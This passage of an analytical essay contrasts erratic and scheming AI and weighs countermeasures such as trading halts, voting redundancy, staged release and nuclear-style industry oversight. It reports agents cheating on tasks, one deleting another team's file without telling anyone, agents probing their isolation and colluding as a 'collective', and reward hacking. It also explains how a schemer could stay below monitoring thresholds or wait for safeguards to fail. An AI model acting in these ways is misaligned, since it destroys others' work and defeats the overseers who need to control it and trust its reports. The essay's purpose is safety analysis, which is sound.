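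Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, comes closer to measuring a tendency. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without telling anyone. Across 20 models, the rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

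A rate above 50% clearly shows a tendency to cheat, but a low average is ambiguous. A model would score 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario out of 25, or if it cheated on one run in 25 in every scenario. Engineers could find and study a fault confined to one scenario, whereas occasional cheating in every scenario is the kind of erratic behavior that matters for accidents. Breaking the score down by scenario would distinguish the two patterns, but occasional cheating would be hard to detect with only five repeats of each variant.

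GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score on both the exam and the cheating test. Nothing in these results suggests that it is scheming, but good scores alone are not enough to distinguish better training from an ability to recognise tests. The same is true for the newer Claude models in AISI's simulations.

### Telling them apart

The most useful sign is probably whether an AI behaves differently when it thinks people are watching. An erratic AI has no reason to behave better when watched.

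Even this sign can mislead, because tests are usually shorter and simpler than real work. Summer Yue's email agent behaved well on a small test mailbox and badly on her real one, but it was not faking good behavior in the test. A fair comparison keeps the task identical and changes only who the AI believes will see its work. Anthropic did something close to this and found that Claude Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm if told that nobody would read the answer. The model seemed to have no goal beyond its task, so such a gap can also come from recklessness or a habit of saying what sounds acceptable.

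The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts. The last four signs fit both.

| Sign | If the AI is erratic | If the AI is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same task many times | Failures come and go, with no common purpose | Harmful acts serve the same end when they occur |
| Changing only whether the AI thinks it is being watched | Little difference | Better behaviour when watched |
| Running many more tests | Rare faults gradually turn up | Few turn up, unless the AI mistakes a test for real use |
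| Minor incidents in daily use | Common, and some harm the AI's own task | Few, or with signs of concealment |
| Altered records or secret messages between agents | Unlikely, except by accident | Likely if they help to hide the goal |
| Capability and consistency rising together | Fewer accidents, as training improves | A more capable and more focused schemer |
| A long clean record | The fault is rare or its trigger has not occurred | The AI is waiting |
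| One harmful act that nobody can explain | A lapse | A failed or unfinished plan |
| A false account of what happened | A made-up answer | A lie |

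## How the countermeasures differ

A developer who cannot tell whether a model is erratic or scheming still has to protect people from it. Engineers have spent more than a century protecting people from machines that have no intentions, and several of their methods apply to AI with little change. Most of these methods assume that the machine is not trying to defeat them. That assumption holds for a stuck valve and for an AI that has lost track of its instructions, but it may well fail for a scheming AI.

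### Trading halts

A circuit breaker is a rule or device that automatically halts a system when its behaviour leaves set bounds. Stock exchanges have long used them. In June 2010, a month after the flash crash, the SEC approved a five-minute pause in any share whose price moved sharply within five minutes. Two years later it approved a replacement, limit up-limit down. Exchanges now calculate a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies, and refuse trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

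This rule was tested severely on 24 August 2015, when worries about the Chinese economy sent US shares down steeply at the opening. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 halts. Most were in exchange-traded funds, baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute these pauses to a burst of trading just as the firms that normally stand ready to buy pulled back. Those firms keep a fund's price in line with its contents by trading one against the other, which is difficult when some of the contents have stopped trading. Halts that made sense for each share separately had therefore created a new way for shares and funds to disrupt one another. Some funds sold for far less than the shares inside them were worth, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws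 SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

Another rule covers the whole US market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. South Korea's thresholds are 8%, 15% and 20%, and the index has to stay below one of them for a minute before trading stops, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (2026). The table shows the four American halts of March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and two of the Korean halts of 2026.

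| Date | Index | Fall that triggers a halt (%) | Time of halt | Change at the close (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6 |
| 12 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5 |
| 16 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0 |
| 18 March 2020 | S&P 500 | 7 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2 |
| 26 June 2026 | KOSPI | 8 | 12:10 p.m. | −5.8 |
| 28 July 2026 | KOSPI | 8 | 10:14 a.m. | −10.8 |

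On four of the six days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because investors had real bad news to react to. A halt gives people time to find out whether a fall has a reason, and it can only be expected to reverse a fall that has no reason.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the American rule had worked as intended. Trading in more than 9,000 shares stopped on time, and prices swung less after it resumed. But the futures exchange CME still had to be told of each halt on a conference call, and it stopped its own trading about a minute later, by which time traders had exchanged some 4,400 contracts. The exchanges were judging their own rule, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*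 reached a similar conclusion. It found that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares.

The main objection is that a trading halt can hasten the fall it is meant to stop. Traders who fear being locked in may rush to sell as the threshold approaches, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derived the effect from a mathematical model and found support for it in market data. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found no such effect in March 2020, according to its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster near the threshold, but that it is hard to say what would have happened without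 a circuit breaker.

China had the worst experience with circuit breakers. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt at a 5% move and a full closure at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) examines these four events. Because the thresholds were only two points apart, anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once. The authorities dropped the rule within the week.

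South Korea also has a milder brake, nicknamed the sidecar, that applies only to automated trading. Edaily reports that on 26 June 2026 the exchange suspended sell orders from trading programs for five minutes because futures prices had stayed more than 5% down for over a minute. The index kept falling, and the full halt came 58 minutes later. The same thing happened on 28 July, with the sidecar at 9:06 and the halt at 10:14, according to The Korea Times' *'Black Tuesday'* (2026). Stopping the programs was evidently not enough, probably because people wanted to sell too. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that by 6 November the exchange had used its circuit breaker ten times that year. It had halted its main market only six times before 2026, going by the count in Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone*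 (2026).

Halts suit erratic AI well because they work without anyone knowing why the system has gone wrong. But they need a measurement that shows trouble early, and the trading pause in Wang and Saxena's simulated market never started. They also need a safe state to stop in, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop for 15 minutes the way a market can. A scheming AI that knew the threshold for a halt could keep its activity just below it.

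### Redundancy and second opinions

Engineers often protect a system from a faulty part by installing several and following the majority. Suppose that three AI systems each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two fail or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%. If the three always fail on the same questions, it stays at 10%, and the owner has paid for two useless systems. In between, the benefit shrinks in proportion to the overlap. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two systems' errors, and shared causes make all three fail together, then

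majority error = *ρ* × 10% + (1 − *ρ*) × 2.8%

The AI forecasters that Wang and Saxena mention had a correlation of about 0.68. Three systems with that correlation would still be wrong 7.7% of the time.

Independent errors are hard to achieve even when people try. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, which students had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independent programs would have. AI models have more in common than those students' programs did, since developers train them on much of the same text. Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models grow, which would make voting less useful as people give models more important work.

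Voting among copies of a single model removes scattered errors but leaves consistent ones, and can even make them more frequent. If each of three independent attempts at a question has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time. Extra instruments can also confuse people. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which made it harder for the operators to tell what was happening.

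A vote also has to come before the action. When nine programs each propose a repair to a piece of software, the extra proposals make the repair safer because an engineer can compare them and discard eight. If nine agents each work on the live system instead, one deletion by any of them is enough to lose the data. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of making a disastrous deletion, the chance of at least one rises to 8.6%.

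For long jobs, this means checking as the work proceeds. An agent that takes 100 steps with a 1% chance of error at each has only a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake. If three independent agents vote on every step before it is carried out, the chance rises to 97%. Voting takes about three times the computation, and the gain depends on the same assumption of independence, because an early misunderstanding shared by all three agents would go uncorrected.

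### Undoing mistakes and slowing them down

Making an error reversible is often easier than preventing it. Summer Yue's agent would have done little harm if it had only been able to move her emails to a folder that emptied after 30 days. Markets can sometimes undo mistakes too. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began. A developer can sort an agent's possible actions by how hard they are to reverse, let it take the easily reversed ones freely, and require a delay or a person's approval for the rest. But many actions are reversible only for a while. Deleting a false public message, for example, doesn't undo what people have already done because of it.

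Staged release limits how many people a new fault can affect. In the story of the driverless taxis that braked for pictures of Bruce Springsteen, a faulty update could cause 3,000 collisions in the two hours before the company withdrew it. If the company had sent the update to 1% of its taxis first, there would have been about 30 collisions in that time. Staged release works less well for rare triggers. If a trigger turns up on one day in 10,000, a week-long trial has less than a 0.1% chance of including such a day.

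Slack between systems gives people time to notice a failure before it spreads. In Perrow's theory of accidents, tightly coupled systems leave no time to improvise. A hospital with a week's supply of medicine can survive two days of confusion in its automated ordering, while one that relies on hourly deliveries cannot. However, slack looks like waste when nothing goes wrong, and loosening may help only up to a point. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a trade-off in which decentralising an organisation loosens the links between its parts but makes the whole more complex. The organisations with the best safety records seem to manage this trade-off by letting staff on the spot make decisions while training everyone in the same priorities.

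### Looking for hazards in advance

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* agreed that future AI failures would probably look like industrial accidents, and suggested using Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts start with the losses they want to avoid and list every command a controller can give. For each command, they then ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon.

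Arnold and Toner's chlorine leak shows how this might work. The AI in that story controls the plant's exhaust vents, so an analyst would ask what happens if it leaves them open during a gas release. A poison cloud would form over Cleveland, whatever the reason for the mistake. The plant could then fit a simple gas detector that closes the vents without relying on the AI. The analyst doesn't have to understand the AI or foresee the windstorm that disrupts its sensors, which is especially useful with language models because nobody can list their faults in advance. But the method does require a list of the AI's possible commands, which is easy to write for a vent controller but practically endless for an agent that can write its own programs.

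Testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues trained an AI system while choosing the disturbances most likely to make it fail. This exposed failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed. An AI trained only on random noise can therefore look robust despite having a catastrophic weakness.

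### Bhardwaj and the nuclear example

Nuclear power companies already combine many of these methods. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj urges AI companies to learn from them. He argues that the largest AI companies are hostages of one another. If one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, its rivals may feel free, or even forced, to do the same. One disaster, such as a power grid failure or a mass misdiagnosis, could damage them all. He considers government regulation essential, but thinks the companies should act before they lose their credibility and face legal consequences, and that the nuclear industry shows this is possible.

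American power companies reached a similar conclusion after Three Mile Island, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects its members' plants and shares lessons from operating data around the world. The chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", according to *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, an E&E News report (Camacho, 2026). The report also says that INPO rests on the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear company. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan gives this premise some support, because it led Germany to close all its reactors.

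AI companies have less reason than nuclear operators to inspect one another. Reddy, writing about insurance for AI, describes how the US Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any one plant, so each has a financial interest in how carefully the others work. AI companies have no such arrangement, and a rival's disaster might even bring them customers. Shared reputation could partly replace shared liability. Just Security published a warning in 2025 that a single large disaster could do to AI what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. But reputation gives companies a reason to watch one another only if the public blames the whole industry for a disaster, and people may instead blame one company.

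The industries also differ in experience. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safety of existing reactor designs to decades of trial and error, trained and accredited operators, models of how reactors fail, and close supervision by regulators. AI companies replace their designs within months and have no comparable models of how their systems fail. Even in nuclear power, these practices don't spread easily to newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors takes part in INPO's scheme for suppliers.

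INPO also works alongside a regulator that can shut a plant down. In September 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary safety accord under which AI companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that the accord cannot be effectively enforced. Supporters of voluntary schemes seem to think promises are not enough. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and directs two of its seven recommendations to national regulators.

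These objections count against copying INPO's structure more than its methods. AI companies could share reports of near misses, as airlines do, without first agreeing on who pays for accidents. A more basic limit is that reactors don't try to deceive inspectors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear experience and finds that they apply that experience to four problems, including domestic safety regulation and international security. Bhardwaj's comparison falls under safety regulation. It offers good advice about careless companies and unreliable machines, but very little about a machine with aims of its own.

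### Safeguards against an opponent

Safety engineers rely on separate failures rarely happening at the same time. Suppose an erratic AI makes a dangerous mistake on one day in 1,000, and the safeguards around it are all out of order on one day in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide on average once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. A scheming AI that can tell when the safeguards are down can wait for such a day, which will come after 1,000 days on average, or less than three years, and it might also help cause the safeguards to fail.

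Protection against scheming has to work even when the AI knows about it and chooses when to act. The 2026 break-ins suggest that this is a sensible standard for reckless agents too, since OpenAI's agents searched for gaps in their isolation and found one their developers had overlooked.

Developers also need evidence about a model's motives, which accident investigators can mostly do without. The gas detector at the chlorine plant works whatever the AI intends, but someone deciding whether to give a model more power has to know how it will use that power. Asking the model is not enough. Williams and Yampolskiy mention experiments on patients whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected, in which the left half confidently invented reasons for things the right half had done. A model could likewise give a false account of itself without lying, so researchers need evidence that doesn't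 depend on what the model says. They also need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work.

### Where both kinds of protection agree

An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it by mistake or on purpose. Limited permissions are probably the most worthwhile of these measures, because they reduce the damage from every kind of failure, including misuse by people. But users tend to grant broad access because an agent that keeps asking for permission is annoying.

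Both kinds of AI also need a reliable stopping method. One that depends on the agent reading and obeying an instruction is unreliable if the agent is confused and useless if it is hostile. People have to practise using the method too. US exchanges test their market-wide halts four times a year, and the 2021 report recommended that important trading firms confirm each year that they had taken part in the tests.

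Backups help after a deletion, whether the agent was erratic or scheming, provided that it could not reach them. After an erratic failure, people can restore the data, correct the fault and restart the agent. If they suspect scheming, they also have to ask what else the agent did and whether to trust any of its work.

### Where they conflict

Having many copies of a model check one another is a reasonable defence against scattered mistakes. But if the model is scheming, the checkers may share the aim of the agent they are checking. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) reports that something like this happened among OpenAI's agents, which called themselves a "collective". Using models from different companies reduces both dangers, but the models may still make some of the same errors or cooperate with one another.

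Correcting visible faults can also backfire. In an invented example, a model commits 90 careless violations and 10 concealed ones in a year, and its developers catch 80% of the careless kind and 20% of the concealed kind, or 74 in all. If training then removes exactly the behaviour they caught, 18 careless violations and 8 concealed ones remain the following year, and at the same detection rates the developers catch only 16. Detected violations have fallen by nearly 80%, but concealed violations have fallen by only a fifth and now make up almost a third of the total. Good training might also remove the underlying habit. But while a falling count is good news if the model is erratic, it may mean that the warning signs have gone if the model is scheming.

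The two approaches also differ on how much to publish. Developers can learn from each other's published failures, but models can also read what people publish about tests, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Developers can describe what went wrong without publishing the exact test, but that makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

Making a model more coherent is the most awkward countermeasure, because it makes the model more effective at whatever it is trying to do and so adds to safety only if the goal is sound. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that developers should focus on stopping agents from blundering into danger, and proposes training them on "landmine" situations, in which the crucial warning came long ago or the agent has to look for it. Present training tasks mostly allow retries and seldom punish one careless act severely.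 The proposal makes sense for an agent like Yue's, which forgot an instruction. But an agent that remembers its instructions better would also remember its own plans better, and the post concedes that "we may one day regret making them coherent enough to scheme."

### Does the evidence favour work on reward hacking?

Hägele and colleagues conclude from their measurements that if capable AI is more likely to be a hot mess than to pursue a wrong goal coherently, research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important. This is surprising at first, because reward hacking is a consistent error, and their main finding is that errors on long tasks are mostly inconsistent. That finding might seem to favor work on reliability instead.

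Their reasoning depends on dividing bias into two parts:

bias = (model's average behaviour − trained goal) + (trained goal − intended goal)

Suppose the developers want an answer of 10, their scoring system mistakenly rewards 8, and the model's answers average 7. The total bias is −3, of which −1 is the model's failure to reach the trained goal and −2 is the developers' mistake in setting it. As the model improves, its answers settle on 8, which removes the variance and the model's share of the bias but leaves the developers' share. Hägele and colleagues worry that the developers' share would be most of the remaining error in a very capable model.

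The arithmetic is sound, and it explains why better models don't correct a bad scoring system. But the experiments provide little evidence about how large that part of the bias is, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined right answers and believed that the goals were specified properly. The argument also depends on training bringing the model close to the trained goal, which people who fear scheming doubt. RobertM objects that the recommendation depends on the claim that larger models don't become more coherent, which he thinks the paper's results contradict.

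One of the paper's authors replied to him that a schemer would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true only once the schemer has begun to act, so low bias is no reason to search less for one that is still waiting.

The recommendation has better support outside the paper, from the Hugging Face attack, Gray Swan's cheating rates and Anthropic's finding that cheating learned in training can lead to worse misbehaviour. Work on reward hacking may therefore prevent some deeper problems as well as obvious ones, as long as developers remove the incentive to cheat rather than just punish the cheating they catch.
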